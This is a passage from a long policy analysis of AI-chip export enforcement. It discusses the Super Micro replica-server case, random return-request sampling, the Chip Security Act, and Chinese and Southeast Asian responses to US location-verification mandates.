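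The conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The Department of Justice says they staged thousands in all. Some of the same replicas were on display when Commerce inspected that December. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, and a broker allegedly relabelled the replicas before the visit, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but don't say whether it succeeded.

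Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

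### Why a matching serial number is weak evidence

A better registry would not have exposed the replicas, because a sticker taken from a genuine server carries a number that matches the records.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for disturbed labels and check that the equipment works. For stronger evidence, an inspector can quickly screen serial numbers first, then check a powered-on chip's cryptographic proof of identity. Testing a few servers can be enough. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, switching on any one exposes the fraud. If only a tenth are replicas, testing 30 at random finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If the warehouse doesn't have enough electricity to run an AI server, the inspector could choose a few to be tested elsewhere.

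Inspectors can also check whether the customer's account is plausible. Even without an exact inventory, they may notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds. The false leases in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to dispel such doubts.

Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes three other prosecutions involving similar tricks. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty after exporting H100 and H200 chips with papers that listed them as "Computer Servers". Prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". They accused a Canadian executive of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

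### What smugglers can and cannot teach

The Super Micro case is more useful for what it shows about people than for the copied stickers, which any engineer could have predicted. A laboratory trial of attestation would test the key, the software and the network, but it probably wouldn't include a senior executive who overrules the compliance staff, a compromised auditor, or a man posing as a lawyer's assistant. Treaty inspectors could face the same problems on a larger scale, since a government can order a whole data centre's staff to lie. So the claim that real cases teach more than trials is well supported for inspections.

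The argument has much less support for timed location checks. None of these prosecutions involved a smuggler who had to defeat one. Smugglers tend to use the easiest trick that works, and they don't need to extract a key from a chip while moving a sticker is enough. Enforcement could go on for years without revealing anything about the attacks a state would try. Smugglers might try harder attacks once the easy ones stopped working, but only if the profits still justified the effort.

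Unlike real cases, trials also show how many hidden chips inspectors miss. If a test team hides 100 chips and inspectors find 70, the miss rate is 30 percent. In real enforcement, investigators learn mostly from the smugglers they catch and can only estimate how many they missed. BIS could get both kinds of evidence by paying a team to try to deceive its inspectors at working data centres. A treaty party deciding how far to trust a method would need the resulting miss rate more than a list of convictions.

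### Random return requests

Return requests would let inspectors check chips without travelling. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to send in the chips with those numbers, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Owners would ship them by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine and return them. A chip that came late, showed signs of tampering or did not come at all would trigger an investigation.

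A small random sample can reveal a fairly small loss. Suppose 1 percent of the registered chips have gone to China and can't be returned. Each request then has a 99 percent chance of choosing a chip that is still available. The chance that 300 requests include at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

BIS would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of noticing a problem. The size of the fleet hardly affects this result, provided it is much larger than the sample, so 300 requests work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. If all 300 chips come back, BIS has evidence that fewer than 1 percent are missing, because a clean result would otherwise be unlikely. A treaty party could use such a limit to judge how large a violation it might have overlooked.

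Smaller losses require many more requests. For a fleet of a million chips, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| Chips missing | Share of the fleet | Requests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 80 | 0.008% | 37,000 |

The strictest treaty proposal discussed earlier would ban training runs that about 80 chips could complete in a year. Return requests are much better suited to finding bulk diversion than to enforcing that limit.

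The burden on honest owners should be small at the lower end, with 300 chips requested, because data centres already replace chips that break. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year. That would mean 4,500 replacements a year in a fleet of a million. BIS could also lend owners spare chips while it examined theirs. At 37,000 requests, the programme would remove about eight times as many chips as ordinary failures do.

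Breakdowns would also cause false alarms. They would take about 0.45 percent of the registered chips out of service within a year. If owners did not report replacements and no longer had the broken chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 74 percent of the time. BIS would spend much of its effort on these cases unless the registry recorded replacements.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, while CSET's comparison of methods failed mail-in requests on security. An owner could send a replica or put the requested serial number on a different chip. To check, embassy staff could power up each chip and ask for its cryptographic proof, but they would need suitable equipment and training. Someone who still controlled the diverted chips might also retrieve one before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few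 hours. That would be much harder for a smuggler who had sold thousands of chips to many buyers.

Return requests can cover chips that are switched off or in storage, which landmark servers cannot reach. A treaty could use the same sampling method, but China would be very unlikely to send chips from a sensitive data centre to an American embassy, so the parties would need an examination site they all accepted.

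### Money, deadlines and staff

The Chip Security Act would give Commerce deadlines for the first rule and for the later studies of tampering. No treaty research programme has such deadlines, and a treaty cannot create comparable pressure while nobody is negotiating one.

Pressure from Congress may already have influenced Nvidia. The company announced its location software seven months after the bill was introduced, and made it compulsory for some foreign customers the same week Huang testified to the Senate. Nvidia may have had other reasons, but treaty research has not led to a comparable tool being installed on 100,000 chips.

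Treaty research receives some public money. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report. But they note that non-profit, open-source projects to design secure chips and software usually have limited resources, and name OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra as promising examples of such projects. Anyone can examine these projects' designs, which would make them a better starting point for rival states than a company's private design.

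The Act may direct little money to such work, because it allows audits and formal company statements and requires no new hardware. Under a weak rule, companies would spend on compliance staff and lawyers, and engineers would learn very little.

The Super Micro case is also a reason to be cautious about company statements. Charles Liang, the company's chief executive, said the accused had deceived the company. If he is right, its managers could have honestly signed a false statement about their customer's servers.

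BIS is expected to get only ten extra employees for the whole mandate, so it has limited capacity to learn from the mandate. Finding out what it costs to break a chip's protections takes a laboratory and skilled attackers. Commerce could ask for help from its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already runs a programme for validating cryptographic equipment. Without such help, the required studies might only summarise what the industry has told the department.

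Other checks would also need staff. Embassies that received chips would need secure storage, standard procedures and people trained to recognise fakes. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. To save labour, they propose an online platform where language models would review export documents. BIS already has the authority to review these documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

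Because BIS is short of staff, location mandates would leave much of the work to private companies. Chipmakers would write the firmware and set up the landmark servers, and accredited auditors could carry out inspections. This would make the programme affordable, but Nvidia and the auditing firms would gain much of the experience.

Money was probably never the main obstacle to a basic location check. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia at Huang's hearing of spending $5 million on lobbying against his Gain AI Act, more than five times the estimated cost of the firmware. Treaty research faces the more expensive problem of building hardware that can withstand attack by a state. The Act would fund that work only if Commerce chose to make its later studies demanding.

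### Passing the lessons to other states

Much of what BIS learns could stay secret. The most useful findings, such as which attacks worked and how much they cost, might end up in the classified annex that the Act allows.

Commercial secrecy is another barrier. Exporters file shipment details electronically, and BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can read them. The government does not publish the filings, for commercial and national-security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS would have to build a secure system before even its own accredited auditors could see the relevant data. Giving access to a treaty body with Chinese members would be much harder. Chipmakers would also be reluctant to reveal firmware that competitors could copy.

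Cooperation can be difficult even between friendly countries. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given its investigation only limited cooperation. The company replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had fully cooperated with the American and Taiwanese authorities. Whichever account is right, Singapore did not get all the company records it wanted.

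Publishing a weakness can also help smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald publicly describe several ways to cheat a timed check. Such general warnings do little harm, because a capable smuggler could work out these methods anyway, and they help designers everywhere. But a smuggler could immediately use the exact delay that triggers an investigation, the date of an inspection or the name of an informant, and another government wouldn't need any of these details to build a better system.

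Flaws in the chips themselves are harder to handle. BIS and the manufacturer can keep a software flaw quiet until they fix it and then publish the details, but a hardware flaw may have no fix for the millions of chips already in use. BIS would then have a strong reason to stay silent for years, and American intelligence agencies might want to exploit the flaw. A treaty partner that relied on the same chips, however, would need to know about it immediately.

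Governments can learn some lessons from enforcement without any agreement to share them. Prosecutors published details of the replica scheme, with photographs, because they had to justify their charges, and inspectors in Beijing can read the account as easily as those in Washington. Liaw's trial may reveal more. Aarne and Petrie also propose letting independent security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and attack them. If BIS supported such a programme for exported chips, outsiders could reproduce its findings.

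Other states will probably learn about inspection methods, sampling plans and common types of fraud. They probably won't learn the detailed results of attacks on chips unless Commerce decides early to publish them after a fixed delay.

### Could a cheap standard crowd out a better one?

An export check could also hinder a treaty by becoming entrenched. Once companies have paid for one system and auditors have learned to use it, they will resist replacing it. Congress may consider the problem solved, and officials who later proposed a stronger design would have to explain why the existing one was no longer good enough.

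Aarne and Petrie give reasons to expect the early designs to be poor. Chipmakers rush to release products before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing. Buyers can rarely judge how secure a chip is, so they don't reward better security. Designers of commercial products also plan for weaker attackers than a treaty would face. And a manufacturer's security features may be so closely tied to the rest of its chip that other manufacturers can't copy them, which would be a serious problem for a treaty that had to cover both Nvidia and Huawei.

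The best reply is that no strong standard is available now, so blocking the weak one would leave nothing in its place. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology, and to replace it later. They also point out that some parts are easier to adapt than others. Experts can examine software, firmware and a security processor's logical design after the fact, but physical tamper protection is a less mature science, and rival states may have to develop it together from the start. A location check that runs mainly on software would leave tamper protection unsolved, but would not commit anyone to a bad design for it. Data centres also replace their AI chips every few years, which gives designers regular chances to introduce something better.

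This reply is convincing only if somebody replaces the interim standard. Commerce could end each later assessment without requiring anything new. Nvidia's tool may be harder to displace than the legal rule, because the rule would specify a result and allow several ways to achieve it, whereas the tool is a working product that BIS could use without building its own. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to publish how their checks communicate, so that others could run them, and by approving each tool for only a few years. To renew the approval, the supplier would have to show that its tool still withstood current attacks.

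## Whether US mandates make China less willing to accept hardware verification

Even a well-designed location check could harm a future treaty if China came to see all such checks as tools of American control. The argument for this has four premises. The first two are that Chinese officials regard location features as a way for the United States to reach into Chinese systems, and that they would be just as suspicious of verification equipment the two countries had designed together. The other two are that China might have accepted some kind of hardware verification without the mandates, and that the suspicion will last long enough to affect negotiations that may be years away.

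All four premises have to be true for the mandates to do a treaty much harm. A Chinese regulator has publicly treated location features as a security risk, which is good evidence that the suspicion exists. The evidence for the other three premises is much weaker.

### The H20 summons

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers of the H20, an AI chip less powerful than the company's leading models. Around the same time, Chinese agencies began to warn about foreign chips. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, posted a notice that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain back doors, which a manufacturer could use to switch on a microphone or collect data. The ministry suggested Chinese chips and operating systems for the most confidential positions. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia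 Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates parts of the notice. In the same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit evidence. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

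A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, which is tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it.

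Geopolitechs considered the link to American location proposals the main difference between this case and earlier ones. The regulator also treated locating a chip and switching it off as a single problem. They are technically separate, and Transformer points out that locating a chip by timing its reply needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. But the regulator had some reason to connect them, because the Chip Security Act, as introduced two months earlier, would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

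Chinese engineers also can't verify the distinction for themselves, because they can't rule out hidden functions in a finished chip, and a later firmware update could add new ones. Even if an American engineer truthfully says the check is harmless, a Chinese official can't be sure of it.

### Guidance against buying

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of domestic companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

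Remarks by two members of Trump's cabinet also provoked China that summer. Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could help slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after these remarks. The Chinese government might have discouraged purchases to protect Huawei, or because it resented the remarks, even if nobody in Congress had proposed tracking chips.

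In December 2025, Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200. TRT World reported that analysts doubted Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. The official press continued to play down the need for Nvidia's products. In March 2026, Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, ran a headline citing an analyst's view that Nvidia's products had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. The headline is listed among the related stories in *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

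### The 879,868 approved chips

Chinese companies were still interested in the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, sellers asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. These figures come from records that Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

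The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The ride-hailing company Didi received approval for almost 100,000 chips, three quarters of them from AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

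These figures suggest that suspicion did not stop companies from wanting American chips. An exporter has to name the customer and the quantity, so most of the 3.4 million presumably had a buyer. Some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the number. The requests also began in the same month that Nvidia announced its location software, but the software was still optional, so buyers may not have worried about it.

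Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by May 2026. In July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

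The missing deliveries were not necessarily all Chinese refusals. The American plan included a 25 percent fee for the US government, and Nvidia said its approvals had strict conditions and limited volumes, any of which could have delayed or prevented a sale. Chinese officials may also have told companies not to take delivery, but BIS's licence records would not show that. Nvidia's decision to stop could have been a response to pressure in Washington or to obstacles in China.

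Nvidia's other Chinese sales are weak evidence on this question. Eastland reports $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, while Nvidia had said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Both can be true if most of the money came from products such as gaming cards. In that case Chinese buyers still accept many Nvidia products, but not necessarily the kind a treaty would cover.

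### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling shows demand more clearly, since the buyer needs neither government's permission. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that smuggled Nvidia chips supply 22 percent of China's AI computing and rented foreign data centres another 24 percent. Without the rented computing, the smuggled share would be about 29 percent, close to the one-third that Juniewicz estimated for Epoch AI.

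Some of these chips may have reached the organisations that official guidance should have discouraged most from buying them. The 32 B300 chips on China Telecom's network are one possible example, though they could belong to one of its customers. In November 2026, journalists also asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the situation.

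Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want American chips, but they may still worry about tracking, since they can keep a smuggled chip offline. Renting is better evidence of how much they worry. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia entrusts it to American chips in a foreign building, probably with an internet connection, and many have been willing to do so. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reportedly gave up a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia only after Washington restricted such arrangements.

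But technology companies would not decide whether China accepts a treaty's verification system. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator would probably have a say, and they are responsible for risks that a company can ignore. Officials could therefore be deeply suspicious of the chips even if companies are eager to buy them. Owning a chip is also very different from letting a foreign government query it regularly.

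### Official objections in 2026

In July 2026, as Congress prepared to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang criticised the act and two other bills without mentioning back doors or tracking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Liu objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and accused the United States of politicising trade and hobbling Chinese companies. This suggests that tracking may not be China's main concern, but Liu may have been focusing on the other two bills, which would do more direct damage to China by restricting its purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment.

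The November rule on remote access drew a similar response. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the enforcement of US rules in other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic political pressure and rivalry between American departments were driving the policy, an explanation unrelated to the security of the chips.

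The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (Kuai Keji) reported calmly on Nvidia's rule for foreign cloud companies the next day, although the rule makes location software compulsory and might have been expected to revive talk of back doors. The headline described 100,000 chips as "under monitoring", but *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) also cautions readers against thinking of the tool as a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system. The internet regulator had presented Nvidia's technology in nearly the opposite way 16 months earlier. However, one news item does not represent Chinese opinion, and the software is for customers outside China.

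On 4 December, the day after Huang testified to the Senate, Guo said that China opposed politicising technology and exaggerating security in trade, according to ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026). But China's internet regulator had raised a security objection to a traded chip in 2025. Chinese officials evidently choose whichever argument suits the occasion, so it is risky to infer their real concerns from any one statement.

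All these officials and scholars were talking about exports, smuggling and American rules. Their remarks don't show whether China would accept checks on its chips under an agreement that also bound the United States. A government can denounce an American export rule and still accept checks that it helped design, just as it can sign a trade agreement after denouncing American tariffs.

### Other explanations for China's behaviour

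Support for domestic chipmakers could explain much of the record. The Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips along with its warning, and every foreign chip that a Chinese data centre rejects is a possible sale for Huawei. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said at the time of the summons that Nvidia's chips had become dispensable for China, according to The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*. But Chinese companies then asked for millions of American chips. Huawei's output was still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so excluding foreign chips altogether would have been very expensive. A government trying to support domestic chipmakers might instead restrict purchases of foreign chips only where Chinese ones were good enough.

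China may also have raised the issue to gain something in negotiations. Zhang thought Nvidia's chips could "easily be put on the negotiating table", and the summons came during trade talks. Geopolitechs thought the improving relationship gave Nvidia a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, which suggests the outcome depended partly on diplomacy. The Micron review led to direct contact between the Chinese government and two senior American politicians, Chuck Schumer and Gina Raimondo. If the suspicion is mostly a bargaining position, it should do little lasting harm to a treaty, because China could drop it in exchange for something it wanted more.

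China would have been cautious about foreign technology even without the Chip Security Act. Micron failed its review two years before Huizenga introduced the bill, and the Ministry of State Security's notice covered foreign devices and software as well as chips. The August guidance was strictest for government and security work, where a back door would do the most damage. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article on the aftermath of the H20 decision, also describes a broader concern that Washington controls China's supply of the best chips. China would still have reason to fear a sudden export ban if the chips had no location software.

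General caution fits the record best, because it explains both the older cases and the special strictness about sensitive work. Industrial policy probably reinforced it. Neither explains why the regulator cited American tracking proposals in July 2025, so those proposals probably did some additional harm. They gave officials who already distrusted American chips a concrete, recent reason they could quote from Congress.

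### From American chips to jointly built equipment

Suspicion of Nvidia's chips would matter much less to a treaty if it applied only to equipment under American control. The regulator's concern was that a foreign company could track or disable chips inside China. The shared, open-source devices that Baker and colleagues propose would address much of this concern, because Chinese engineers could inspect them.

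One way the suspicion could still spread is through shared technology. If a joint system used the key Nvidia put inside each chip, any doubt about that key would also be a doubt about the system. A separate device on the cables between chips would avoid this problem but raise its own questions about spying.

The spread could also be political. An official who has publicly called location checks a back door would find it awkward to recommend a location check for a treaty, even one with a very different design. Chinese officials who oppose a treaty could cite the history of export controls as an argument against it. The agencies that reviewed foreign chips for security might also review the treaty's equipment, with the same staff and ways of thinking. These effects are plausible but untested, because nobody has yet offered China a jointly designed AI verification device.

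American plans for stronger controls make the political problem worse. If Congress passed both the location requirements and Foster's planned bill on operating licences, Chinese officials could reasonably describe location checks as the first step towards remote shutdown. The Chip Security Act's narrow clause on kill switches would do little to reassure them.

### Whether China would have accepted American hardware anyway

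Supporters of the mandates can reply that China was never likely to accept verification through American chips. Long before the bill, China was reviewing American chips as a possible threat to its infrastructure. If the chance that it would accept was, say, 5 percent before the mandates, they could lower it by at most five percentage points.

This reply is convincing for a treaty that depends on Nvidia's keys, servers and firmware. Even without a location mandate, China would be relying on equipment that its rival had designed and that its own engineers could not fully inspect. The United States would refuse the same arrangement with Huawei's chips, whether or not China had imposed an export mandate on them.

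The reply is weaker for a system under shared control. China might have been considerably more willing to accept such a system in the first place, so the mandates could do more damage. But the system would also resemble the American mandates less, so less suspicion should carry over. The mandates would do the most harm to designs in between, such as an American chip whose verification software Chinese experts had reviewed. China might have accepted this as an interim measure while engineers developed something better, and a history of American tracking could be enough to make it refuse.

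### Checks that run mostly outside China

A second reply is that the mandates would barely affect China, because they mainly concern chips in third countries such as Malaysia. On this view, China has little reason to object to a location check that times signals between a server in Singapore and a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

However, the Act has no general exemption for chips exported to China with a licence. If BIS's rule had been in force when the agency approved the 879,868 chips, and the sellers had shipped them, each chip would have needed an accepted mechanism. A ping would be a poor choice, since the chips could legally be in China. Commerce might prefer audits, which would bring inspectors working to American requirements into the data centres of companies such as Tencent. This problem is mostly hypothetical while sales are stopped, but it would return if the two governments agreed to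 resume them.

Chinese companies also own or use many of the systems in third countries. Aivres, a subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, supplied about $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the operators, the Singaporean companies Megaspeed and Aolani, rented computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. The usage readings that Nvidia's software collects could be sensitive for a tenant with a secret training project.

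So the claim that the mandates affect few Chinese systems is only partly right. Guo complained about checks and controls in third countries, but he described them as interference in China's trade with those countries, not as spying. A treaty check that China and Malaysia had both agreed to would no longer be an example of American long-arm jurisdiction, though China could still dislike it for exposing smuggling. Better enforcement would threaten the 22 percent of China's AI computing that comes from smuggled chips, and that loss would hurt China whatever method the United States used.

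### How long the damage could last

Between July 2025 and the end of 2026, the emphasis in Chinese statements moved from tracking and shutdown to coercion and supply chains. The original concern may have faded, which would be a good sign for a treaty several years away. Or spokespeople may have chosen the argument most likely to appeal to other trading nations, while the security agencies' views stayed the same.

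Changes in law would last longer than changes in wording. On 30 November 2026 the US government warned American companies about six recent Chinese laws and regulations. One risk, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *川普警告美企在陸面臨6風險 陸商務部斥抹黑、干涉內政*, is that China could seize foreign companies' assets for complying with certain foreign sanctions or export controls. China's Ministry of Commerce called the warning a smear. If Beijing applied these powers to location checks, a chipmaker or auditing firm with offices in China might have to choose between meeting a US requirement and avoiding a Chinese penalty. It could then hardly serve as a neutral treaty inspector, at least until China changed its rules.

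A shift to Chinese hardware could be even harder to reverse. If American restrictions lead Chinese companies to fill their data centres with Huawei chips, China will have less reason to care what Nvidia's chips can report. Negotiators would then need a check that worked on Huawei's chips, and the US government would have to decide whether to trust it. But restrictions on sales and rentals would contribute far more to this shift than location checks, which leave a lawful customer's chips working as before.

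### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about what China will do next.

| If the main motive is | China would probably |
|---|---|
| Fear of American tracking | Object most to chips with location features, and relax if reviewers could show that the features were absent |
| Support for domestic chipmakers | Discourage rival foreign chips with or without such features, and relax when Chinese supply runs short |
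| Bargaining | Tighten or relax its guidance around trade talks, whatever the chips can do |
| General security caution | Exclude foreign chips from sensitive work but tolerate them elsewhere |

China's treatment of AMD's chips could help show whether fear of tracking is a motive for blocking Nvidia's. BIS approved both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X for Chinese buyers, but attention in 2025 was on Nvidia's tracking technology. If Chinese officials blocked Nvidia's chips but let companies buy similar ones from AMD, fear of tracking would be a more likely motive, provided AMD had not introduced a comparable tool. Equal treatment would suggest one of the other motives. Making this comparison requires Chinese records of which purchases officials refused and what reasons they gave the buyers.

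If China issued new guidance against American chips soon after Commerce issued a strict rule, and neither trade relations nor Huawei's output had changed, the timing would also suggest that the rule had caused the guidance. A change in Chinese purchasing policy around mid-December 2026 would be much harder to attribute to the Act, because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the G20 summit then.

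None of this would show directly whether suspicion of American chips extends to a joint system, which somebody would have to propose to find out. Officials could use the two countries' AI dialogue to suggest a small trial in which Chinese engineers ran a timed check on Huawei chips, with Chinese keys and landmark servers, while American engineers did the same with Nvidia chips. If China agreed to the trial but refused the same check on imported Nvidia chips, its objection would be mainly to American control. If it refused both, that would suggest it did not want to reveal where its chips were at all, although it might also be holding out for a concession. Researchers could also interview Chinese engineers and officials about such designs, preferably before Commerce issues its rule, so that later interviews could show whether the rule had changed anyone's mind.

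## How countries that host the chips respond

The Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the United States, and other rules keep most advanced AI chips out of China. The checks would therefore run mostly in host countries, where data centres use exported chips. Until November 2026, companies in some of these countries, including Singapore, could buy advanced chips without an American licence. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* links this licence-free access to the growth of data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

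### What the United States already asks of them

The US Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, already requires more of host countries than a location check would. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

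Another part of the rule, which applies worldwide, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt with their servers and cooling. The data centre must explain how it vets its customers and whether anyone in those countries owns or controls them. If it won't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

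The rule also affects chips already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting.

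### Malaysia: permits to leave, but no list of what arrived

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. It adopted the rule under American pressure, but its own customs officers enforce it. They seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October, which the paperwork described as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common number, the two seizures would total about 800 chips. Even the low end of Juniewicz's estimate of smuggling into China is several hundred times larger.

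Malaysia has had much less control over chip imports. It requires no import licence and does not make data centres name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 1 December, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the United States for a list of buyers, so that customs can record the equipment and notice if it leaves. Without such records, officials enforcing an exit permit would mostly catch only the smugglers whose crates they happened to inspect.

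Malaysia's government has been reluctant to accuse companies without evidence. Johari said in November that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because nobody had produced credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the government would comply with the American rules.

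Compliance could be expensive. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The bank CIMB calculated that the new rules would cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia has kept its access to American chips, and data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. But its permit rule did not earn it easier access, and the United States imposed the new licence requirement sixteen months after Malaysia introduced the permits.

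### Singapore: fraud charges instead of export charges

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states. It does prosecute companies that lie to get the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that in July 2026 prosecutors charged executives of the Aperia Group with fraud for allegedly telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. By November the authorities had charged five people and six companies, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. One of the five was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, and the two companies together allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million.

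A fraud charge depends on what the buyer told the seller, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the servers reached China or that Singapore accepts American export law. But a buyer who tells no provable lie may have committed no offence. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence to charge Megaspeed's former director Alice Huang over its server declarations, though they are still investigating the company.

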